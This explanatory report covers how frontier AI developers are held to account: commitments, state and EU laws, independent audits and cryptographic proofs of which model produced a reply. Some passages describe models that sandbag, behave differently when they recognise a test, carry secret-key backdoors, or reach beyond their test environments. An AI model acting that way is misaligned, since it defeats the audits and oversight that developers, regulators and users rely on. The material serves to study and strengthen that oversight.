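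Liability gives companies a reason to look for faults that no rule mentions, and it compensates some of the people they harm. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, and its fines, settlements and buybacks in the United States came to more than $20 billion. Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors was worth $2.5 billion, of which $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families and most of the rest to airlines. A judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025, after the company reached another agreement with prosecutors.

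The threat of such costs did not deter Volkswagen. Suppose cheating saved the company $300 on each of 482,000 cars, or about $145 million. Even a 1 percent chance of a $20 billion bill would have outweighed that saving. The people responsible may have thought discovery less likely than that, expected a much smaller penalty, or been thinking of their own careers. A heavy penalty works best when people expect to be caught, and Volkswagen's cheating went undiscovered for nearly seven years after the first of these cars went on sale in the United States.

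A proof published with its assumptions, like seL4's, can make an investigation quicker. A proof for MCAS would have listed the assumptions that the sensor was accurate and that the pilot would react within four seconds.

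## Commitments, audits and laws for frontier AI developers

An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, but neither the United States nor the European Union requires one before a company releases a general-purpose AI model. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have instead made public promises, and since 2025 several governments have added legal duties. Most of the evidence that developers keep these promises and obey these laws still comes from the developers.

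### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect the models' weights from theft, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. The White House created no mechanism to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

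*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Many of the promises were too vague to score directly, so the researchers wrote their own criteria. For instance, a company "empowers its trust and safety team" if it names such a team and its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to act. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 363, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

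OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Apple 13, and the average was 53. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government.

The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies received full marks because they made no models that generate either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

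A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. For example, a company may guard its model weights well but not disclose how, since the details could help a thief. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence.

A point is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and credited a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

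The scores also don't show what the commitments changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of how safely they behave. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies publish that evidence.

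### A dropped pledge and a new accord

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause without anyone else's consent. Outsiders could see the change in the published policy but could not prevent it. One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, but a promise to pause also matters most when companies are competing.

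On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

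After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January as well.

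These dates improve on the 2023 commitments because it is easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has "empowered" a team. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore report success after very different audits. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards.

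### What evidence the laws demand

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers to examine a model. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they trained and tested them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, test the models against attack and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 91 lets it demand documents. If these are not enough to establish compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

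In the United States, the states have acted first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Such laws generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose the results, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 by also requiring an annual independent audit.

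| Law | Main evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, test results and incident reports; access to the model if needed | The European Commission, since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | State officials, with no compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | State officials, with no compulsory audit |
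| Illinois SB 315 | The same kinds of document, plus an annual audit report | An auditor that the developer hires, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Information about auditors' competence and independence | State officials; developers need not hire an auditor |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate in all three states. If so, the effects of the Illinois audit extend well beyond that state.

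### What the Illinois audit checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as SB 315, applies its audit rule to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons such as biological ones, an AI system carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

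Each year the auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

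The company writes part of the specification for this audit. Its framework must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous and what it does in response, but the law sets neither the thresholds nor the safeguards. A company with a weak framework can follow it exactly and pass, much as the 737 MAX's software met its requirements. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking this rule.

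The duty to report incidents has gaps too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed in 2026 that AI models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. The Illinois definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore have no duty to report a break-in that hurt nobody. Developers have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger.

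The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A European fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover could reach €600 million. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for the penalty. The public is also limited in how well it can detect problems, because incident reports and unredacted audits are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

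### California's rules for auditors

California's two laws of September 2026 address the quality of audits but do not require them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

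The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, and consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. This could give a good verifier's reputation some value to customers and insurers, even though the state does not endorse the systems the verifier assesses.

Under earlier drafts of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The final law makes an audit relevant to such a case but not conclusive. The presumption would have given companies a stronger reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

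### What auditors can learn from a model's answers

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model can prove that it is capable of something dangerous by getting it to do it once, but proving that it never does so is much harder. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary prompt in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 such prompts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day would produce about 100. Skilled red-teamers improve the odds by choosing prompts likely to draw out dangerous answers, but they can still miss a backdoor that is triggered only by a secret key.

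To improve query access, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting auditors see several versions of a model and its written reasoning, and switch off the filters that block harmful prompts and answers. If a model gives instructions for a weapon only with the filters off, the auditor learns that safety depends on the filters and can concentrate on finding ways around them.

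The auditor also needs to know that the model under test is the one customers use, because otherwise even a careful audit might cover a model that the company never released. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the tested and released models' behaviour.

### Weights, training records and embedded evaluators

An auditor with access to a model's weights can study its internals and retrain it. This can help reveal sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. If a model fails a set of hacking problems but solves most of them after training on a few examples, it probably had much of the ability already. Even with the weights, an auditor can't prove that a model is honest, because honesty is so hard to specify.

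Auditors can use training records to check things they cannot determine from the weights, such as whether the company trained the model on the test questions, ran the safety tests it reported, or left out any bad results. Records of computing use can also reveal models that the company did not mention. For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its known projects account for 60 million, the auditor can ask about the other 12 million. The chips may have been idle, or the company may have trained another model.

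These checks depend on the accuracy of records that the company keeps. An auditor can compare the records with electricity use or repeat some of the tests, and cryptographic evidence could make the records harder to falsify.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work alongside staff could see what happens between annual audits, including how the company uses unreleased models. They could also watch managers make decisions, instead of reconstructing those decisions months later from documents the managers wrote.

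How much embedded evaluators can establish will depend on the terms they work under. If the company can exclude them from meetings, or they need its permission to publish, they may be able to tell outsiders very little of what they see. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they examine may also come to adopt the staff's views. Boeing's in-house reviewers had good access but still withheld a test result from the FAA.

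### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much, the word "audited" alone means little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Typical length | Access | How far users must still trust the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to one system, some internal documents and interviews with key staff | Heavily, since the auditor relies on what the company provides |
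| 2. Moderate | Months or more | Some access to the insides of key models, samples of training logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Less, but the audit could still miss deliberate fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, detailed records, authority to examine any concern | Much less, since the audit looks for deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | Very little, since the audit should rule out any deception that matters |

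In January 2026 the paper's contributors judged that only level 1 was already achievable. They expected that, with some investment, level 2 would become possible by the middle of the year, and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 still needed research. Some of the more than 40 contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they may have an interest in more auditing, but they acknowledge that today's audits fall well short of the higher levels.

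The Illinois Act does not specify a level. It requires audits to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but standards for auditing frontier AI are still at an early stage. It gives auditors access to whatever they reasonably need to check compliance, but it does not mention weights or require auditors to test a model. In the first years, an auditor might satisfy the Act mainly by reading documents and interviewing staff.

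The levels also reflect how much of the company an audit covers. A conclusion can be correct about one system but misleading about the whole company. An auditor might approve the public chatbot while employees use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. The company might add a web browser to the chatbot a week after the audit. It might protect the chatbot's customer accounts well but leave the weights on a poorly secured server, where a thief could take the model without its filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

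Brundage and colleagues want audits to state their limits explicitly, as the seL4 proofs do. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. Software would monitor for changes between the main reviews, but a person would still have to judge which changes mattered.

### Who pays the auditor

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year still has a reason not to upset the developer.

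Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

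Brundage and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI. They would have auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for other ways of paying auditors and for a body that audits the auditors. Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because few organisations have the necessary skills and the developers employ many of the people who have them.

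### Models that recognise tests

Even an honest company with an independent auditor can get misleading results if its model behaves differently during tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. The researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they reasoned that they were being tested.

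The result comes from one run, so it does not give a rate for other models. It may also understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. A model that has learned from large amounts of text about AI testing can pick up the signs of a test, such as an oddly convenient chance to misbehave. Nobody has to program this behaviour, as Volkswagen's engineers programmed their defeat device.

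Auditors can make their tests more realistic, keep them secret and change them often. They can also compare test results with records of ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars, but customers' privacy limits auditors' access to those records. Ordinary use may also never include the rare situation the test was meant to imitate.

### What audits can examine that proofs cannot

A good audit can still find problems that a proof about a model would never cover. Suppose a company's framework requires a senior manager to read the risk assessment before approving a release. The records show that staff finished a 200-page assessment at 10:02 and that the manager approved the release at 10:05. The company has the required document and signature, but an auditor who compares the times and interviews the manager can tell that the review was a formality.

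Security also depends on habits that are hard to express as a formula, such as whether engineers share passwords or whether the company listens to staff who raise concerns. Brundage and colleagues argue that knowing about these habits helps an auditor decide how far to trust the company's other information. If several employees describe pressure to cut corners on testing, the auditor has good reason to repeat the tests.

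The law can make such evidence easier to obtain. The Illinois Act bars developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious safety risks for reporting, with reasonable cause, a substantial danger or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, send them monthly updates on any investigation, and generally share the reports with the company's directors every quarter. An employee can point out a danger that neither the framework nor the auditor's checklist mentions.

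Regulators can then use what they learn to update the rules. The California agency must regularly review its criteria for verifiers. Starting in 2029, Illinois officials must report every year on incidents and on any changes the law needs. If incidents like those of 2026 continue, for example, Illinois could extend the reporting duty to cover break-ins that injure nobody.

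## Cryptographic proofs of which model ran

An audit report covers the model that the auditor tested. Afterwards, neither the auditor nor a customer can tell whether the company serves that same model, because replies arrive as plain text and the company supplies the model name shown on the screen. A company could save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, storing the weights with fewer digits, or reusing its answer to a similar question. Song (2026) lists these and other shortcuts in *FlashProve-Next* and notes that customers cannot detect occasional substitutions from the text alone. An intruder on the company's servers could also alter replies.

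Cryptography makes it possible to check which model produced a reply without trusting the company. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It later attaches a zero-knowledge proof to a reply, which shows that the weights with that fingerprint produced the reply and reveals nothing else about them.

### A secret rule that the public can check

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and other computer scientists and lawyers proposed this kind of check for government decisions. One example was a tax authority choosing which returns to audit. The authority cannot publish its rule, because tax evaders would adjust their returns to avoid an audit, but taxpayers want to know that no official has singled them out.

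Suppose the rule is to audit anyone whose deductions exceed 40 percent of their income. Before any returns arrive, the authority adds a long random number to the text of the rule, runs both through a hash function and publishes the result. A hash function turns any file into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. The published string is a commitment because the authority cannot later change 40 percent to 30. The random number stops outsiders from finding the rule by hashing likely guesses.

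For each taxpayer, the authority then proves in zero knowledge that a rule matching the commitment gives this decision on this return. The taxpayer can check the proof without learning the 40 percent figure.

Kroll and colleagues called the resulting property procedural regularity, meaning that the authority fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone. They acknowledged that a rule can be regular and still unfair. The authority could prove further facts about the rule, such as that it never uses a taxpayer's religion, but someone has to state each fact first.

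### FlashProve, step by step

A language model is a far larger rule than the tax authority's, with billions of multiplications for every token. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces such proofs for a large model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The process has four steps:

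1. Commit. The provider computes a fingerprint of the weights and publishes it.
2. Run. The provider answers requests and stores the prompts and replies.
3. Prove. A GPU later goes through a batch of stored requests and produces proofs that the committed weights give the recorded tokens.
4. Verify. The customer's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply. It needs neither a GPU nor the weights.

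The last step is practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 51]

where semicolons separate the rows. The last entry should be 50. Call the three matrices A, B and C. A customer can test the claim without multiplying A by B, by picking a random column of numbers r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If r is (1, 3), then Br is (23, 31), A(Br) is (85, 193) and Cr is (85, 196). The mismatch exposes the error.

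Multiplying two 5,000 × 5,000 matrices the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million. A wrong answer can pass the check for some choices of r, such as (1, 0) in this example. FlashProve calculates in a number system with about 1.8 × 10^19 values. If the customer draws each entry of r at random from these values, a wrong answer passes with a probability of at most one in 1.8 × 10^19.

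This check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, requires the customer to have both matrices. FlashProve's customers must not see the weights, so its proofs use more elaborate random checks on committed data. The random choices come from a hash of what the provider has already fixed, so the provider cannot tailor its earlier answers to them and the customer does not have to take part. Anthropic expects this construction to resist quantum computers, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

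### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of those parameters for each token. The amount of proving work depends on the parameters used, not the total.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the company's main results. The prover handled about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a common data-centre GPU. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 MB, and a processor running 24 threads checked it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes. To reach this speed, the researchers proved 24 requests at a time, which took nearly four minutes, so customers would receive the proof some minutes after the reply. Razzaq reports that the speed fell to about 17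 tokens per second with one request at a time.

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, needed to process the same amount of text, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with processing a prompt. Writing a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead relative to a whole conversation is probably lower.

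According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic's technical report says that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, which would make FlashProve more than 5,000 times as fast. Attestable, a start-up, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

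The rate of 110 tokens per second includes every token in the 1,024-token window, but by default each proof checks only one token, the one that the model ranks highest after that window. Another model could have written the earlier text and the proof would still pass. An optional setting checks every token of the reply with no measurable loss of speed, but it accepts tokens that the model did not rank highest.

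The proof also concerns a version of Maverick that calculates with whole numbers, whereas companies normally run models in floating point. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that the two versions preferred different tokens at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. At the 6.8 percent rate, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match at every position if the differences were independent. Anthropic scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched at every position.

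An honest company that runs the ordinary version therefore cannot prove its replies under the strict test. It would have to serve the whole-number version, always choose the highest-ranked token, and limit each conversation to 1,024 tokens. These restrictions are a bigger obstacle for a commercial chatbot than the cost, which a company could reduce by proving only a few of its replies.

### What Lean covers

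Anthropic's team proved in Lean that the FlashProve protocol is zero-knowledge, complete and sound, although a false claim still has a tiny chance of passing under this definition of soundness.

FlashProve includes two verifiers. The slow one is written in Lean and has a proof that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast one, written in C++ for everyday use, has no such proof, but the two agreed on every test proof. A customer who doubts the fast verifier can run the slow one.

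The prover has not been formally verified either. A bug in it cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim, just as a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem past Lean's kernel. But a bug could reveal some of the weights, which is a risk for the provider. How long a proof takes to produce might also reveal something about the weights, and Infobae reports that Anthropic did not address this problem in the first version.

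The protocol exists as a paper, a Lean description and running code. Anthropic does not promise that the three match. As with the Signal proof, people have to read the Lean statements to check whether the theorem is about the system they are using.

### Which weights, and nothing about truth or safety

A company could publish the fingerprint of a cheap model under the name of an expensive one, and every proof would still pass. Ticong therefore stresses that customers need to get the fingerprint from someone they trust. An auditor could compute the fingerprint of the tested model and print it in the audit report. Customers could then check that their replies came from the audited model, which would be stronger evidence than the statistical comparison that Brundage and colleagues suggest.

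A valid proof shows which weights produced a reply, but not whether the reply is true or safe. If Maverick gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the proof for that reply is still valid. A model with one of the hidden backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe would also produce valid proofs, because the backdoor is part of the committed weights.

### Random choices and replies cut short

A chatbot's replies usually depend on random numbers, so a proof should also cover where those numbers came from. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers to some question recommend a sponsor's product. A provider free to choose the random numbers could generate 100 answers, with a 63 percent chance that at least one recommends the product. That answer would still come from the right model. FlashProve does not check random sampling.

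FlashProve also does not check where a reply ends. If a provider cuts "Take two tablets. Never take them with alcohol" after the first sentence, every remaining token is genuine, so it accepts the result as a shorter reply.

Sable, which Tomer Solberg built at MoonMath.ai, produces proofs that cover every generated token, the random sampling and the stopping rule. The customer supplies a number that helps determine the random choices, so the provider cannot pick them freely. On one GPU, Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents per request.

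Sable calculates with remainders after division by the prime p = 2,130,706,433. The numbers 5 and p + 5 leave the same remainder, so a dishonest provider might substitute one for the other and still satisfy the equations. Solberg rules this out by proving limits on the intermediate values. The danger resembles the overflow in Bentley's binary search, except that a cheater would cause this one deliberately.

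Unlike FlashProve, Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals some values from the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden, but the provider has to make a new commitment after at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests at 24 per batch.

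The independent researcher Liang Song published FlashProve-Next in November 2026. Despite its name, it is a separate project. It lets the company keep its ordinary floating-point service and later checks a random sample of the calculations, with an allowance for rounding. It is also designed to cover sampling, stopping and any hidden instructions that the company adds to prompts.

These advantages come with a weaker guarantee. Under the default settings, a provider could pass even if it got just under half of the computation wrong, or replaced just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Song argues that realistic shortcuts, such as switching to a cheaper model for a whole reply, would exceed that threshold.

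If half of the calculations are wrong, 105 random checks all miss the errors with probability 2^−105. A provider could discard an unlucky attempt and try again, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts. The chance that any of them succeeds is then at most

2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41

Song makes 105 checks in each of three categories, or 315 in total. Reducing the tolerated share of errors from half to a tenth would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much computation.

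| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the main test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
| Arithmetic | Whole numbers | Whole numbers | Floating point |
| What it checks | One token by default, or every token less strictly | Every token | A random sample |
| Covers random sampling | No | Yes | Yes, up to the error threshold |
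| Covers early stopping | No | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | By design, but part of the argument is unfinished |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 8 MB |

### An audit of 300 replies

A company does not have to prove every reply for an auditor to catch substitutions. Suppose it secretly sends 1 percent of requests to a cheaper model. At the end of each month, it commits to a log of every request and reply. The auditor then picks 300 entries at random and demands a proof for each. The chance that all 300 came from the right model is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the auditor finds at least one substitution with probability

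1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The result is almost the same whether the log contains a million replies or a billion. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 46 minutes. If the company replaced only 0.1 percent of replies, the same audit would have a 26 percent chance of finding a replaced reply, and the auditor would need about 3,000 proofs to raise that chance to 95 percent.

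The company must commit to the log before the auditor chooses the 300 requests to check. Otherwise it could run those requests through the right model and record the new replies. Customers should also be able to check that their own conversations appear in the log, or the company could leave out the replies it wanted to hide. The auditor has to count a missing proof as a failure.

The calculation also assumes that every substituted reply fails its check. FlashProve's default setting would not ensure this, because two models often agree on a single token. The audit would have to check each reply in full. Honest replies would also have to pass, which raises the problem of whole-number arithmetic again.

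### Secure hardware and recomputation

Two methods with less overhead can also show which model ran. The first uses a secure processor, which records a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded on the machine and signs it with a key built into the chip. This adds little overhead to running the model, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer to protect the keys, write sound firmware and prevent leaks.

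The provider also has physical possession of the machine that is supposed to prevent it from cheating. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted signing keys from secure Intel and AMD systems. Someone with such a key can forge the signatures. The attack requires physical access, which most intruders lack but the owner of the data centre has.

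In the second method, an auditor runs the same weights on the same prompt with the same random numbers and compares the results. This takes about one ordinary run per reply instead of 72. Some versions allow for rounding by comparing selected intermediate values and tolerating small differences.

Recomputation requires the company to give the auditor its weights and its customers' prompts. Customers have to trust the auditor's report because they cannot repeat the check. An auditor who already holds the weights has little reason to use zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs are more useful when the company will not let the weights leave its servers, or when thousands of customers want to check for themselves.

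A variant replaces the auditor with two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If they disagree, a referee compares their intermediate results at the midpoint of the computation, then at the midpoint of the half where they first diverged, and so on. In a computation of a billion steps, the referee can find the disputed step in about 30 comparisons and only has to recompute that step. This requires exactly repeatable arithmetic, and both servers must have the model's weights.

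### Proofs about training

A proof about a reply takes the finished weights as given, so it doesn't show how the company trained them. The bank that feared a backdoor in its loan classifier would need evidence about the training. A regulator might also want to know whether a company kept a training run under a computing limit or left out certain data.

Researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs of training for small networks. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) tested their system, Kaizen, on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes. A single pass through 50,000 images would need 3,125 steps and take more than a month to prove. Verifying the proof took only 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of training steps.

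Hengrui Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed a method called proof-of-learning, which requires less computation. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training, and a verifier repeats some of the training between saves. The verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences, and other researchers later exploited this tolerance to forge convincing records with less computation than training requires.

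The random audit described above could also reduce the computation needed for cryptographic proofs of training. If proving a training step took 72 times as much computation as running it, proving 300 random steps of a million-step run would add about 2 percent to the total. The audit would have a 95 percent chance of catching a developer who broke the rules in 1 percent of the steps. But a developer might plant a backdoor in far fewer steps, and if they broke the rules in only ten, the audit would have a 0.3 percent chance of catching them. Such an audit remains an idea for frontier models, because the zero-knowledge training systems built so far handle far smaller networks.

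### Checking an international agreement

Two governments that agreed to limit AI training would want to check each other's conduct without revealing their models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing verification technology now so that countries that distrust each other can make such agreements. Anthropic suggests that cryptographic proofs about a model's replies could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

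A data centre's owner could use these proofs to show that its chips were busy answering customers. Suppose the chips can process 100 billion tokens a day, and the owner has a log of 95 billion, from which inspectors pick entries at random and demand proofs. Little capacity would seem to be left for training a new model.

Song points out that a FlashProve-Next proof shows the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU carried it out. A government could therefore answer the requests on secret chips elsewhere and train a model on its declared chips. To rule this out, inspectors would also have to monitor those declared chips, for example through their network connections.

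Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a more direct check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce training records that explained each fingerprint. If a forbidden training run used 2,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, a sample of 150 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors could detect the run only if a sampled chip had saved a fingerprint during it.

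Shavit's scheme is a design for an inspection system that would need new firmware on the chips and a reliable register of who owns them. Inspectors would need the register because they can sample only the chips they know about. Cryptographic proofs cannot reveal a data centre that a government has not declared, so inspectors would have to look for one through other evidence, such as satellite images and electricity records.
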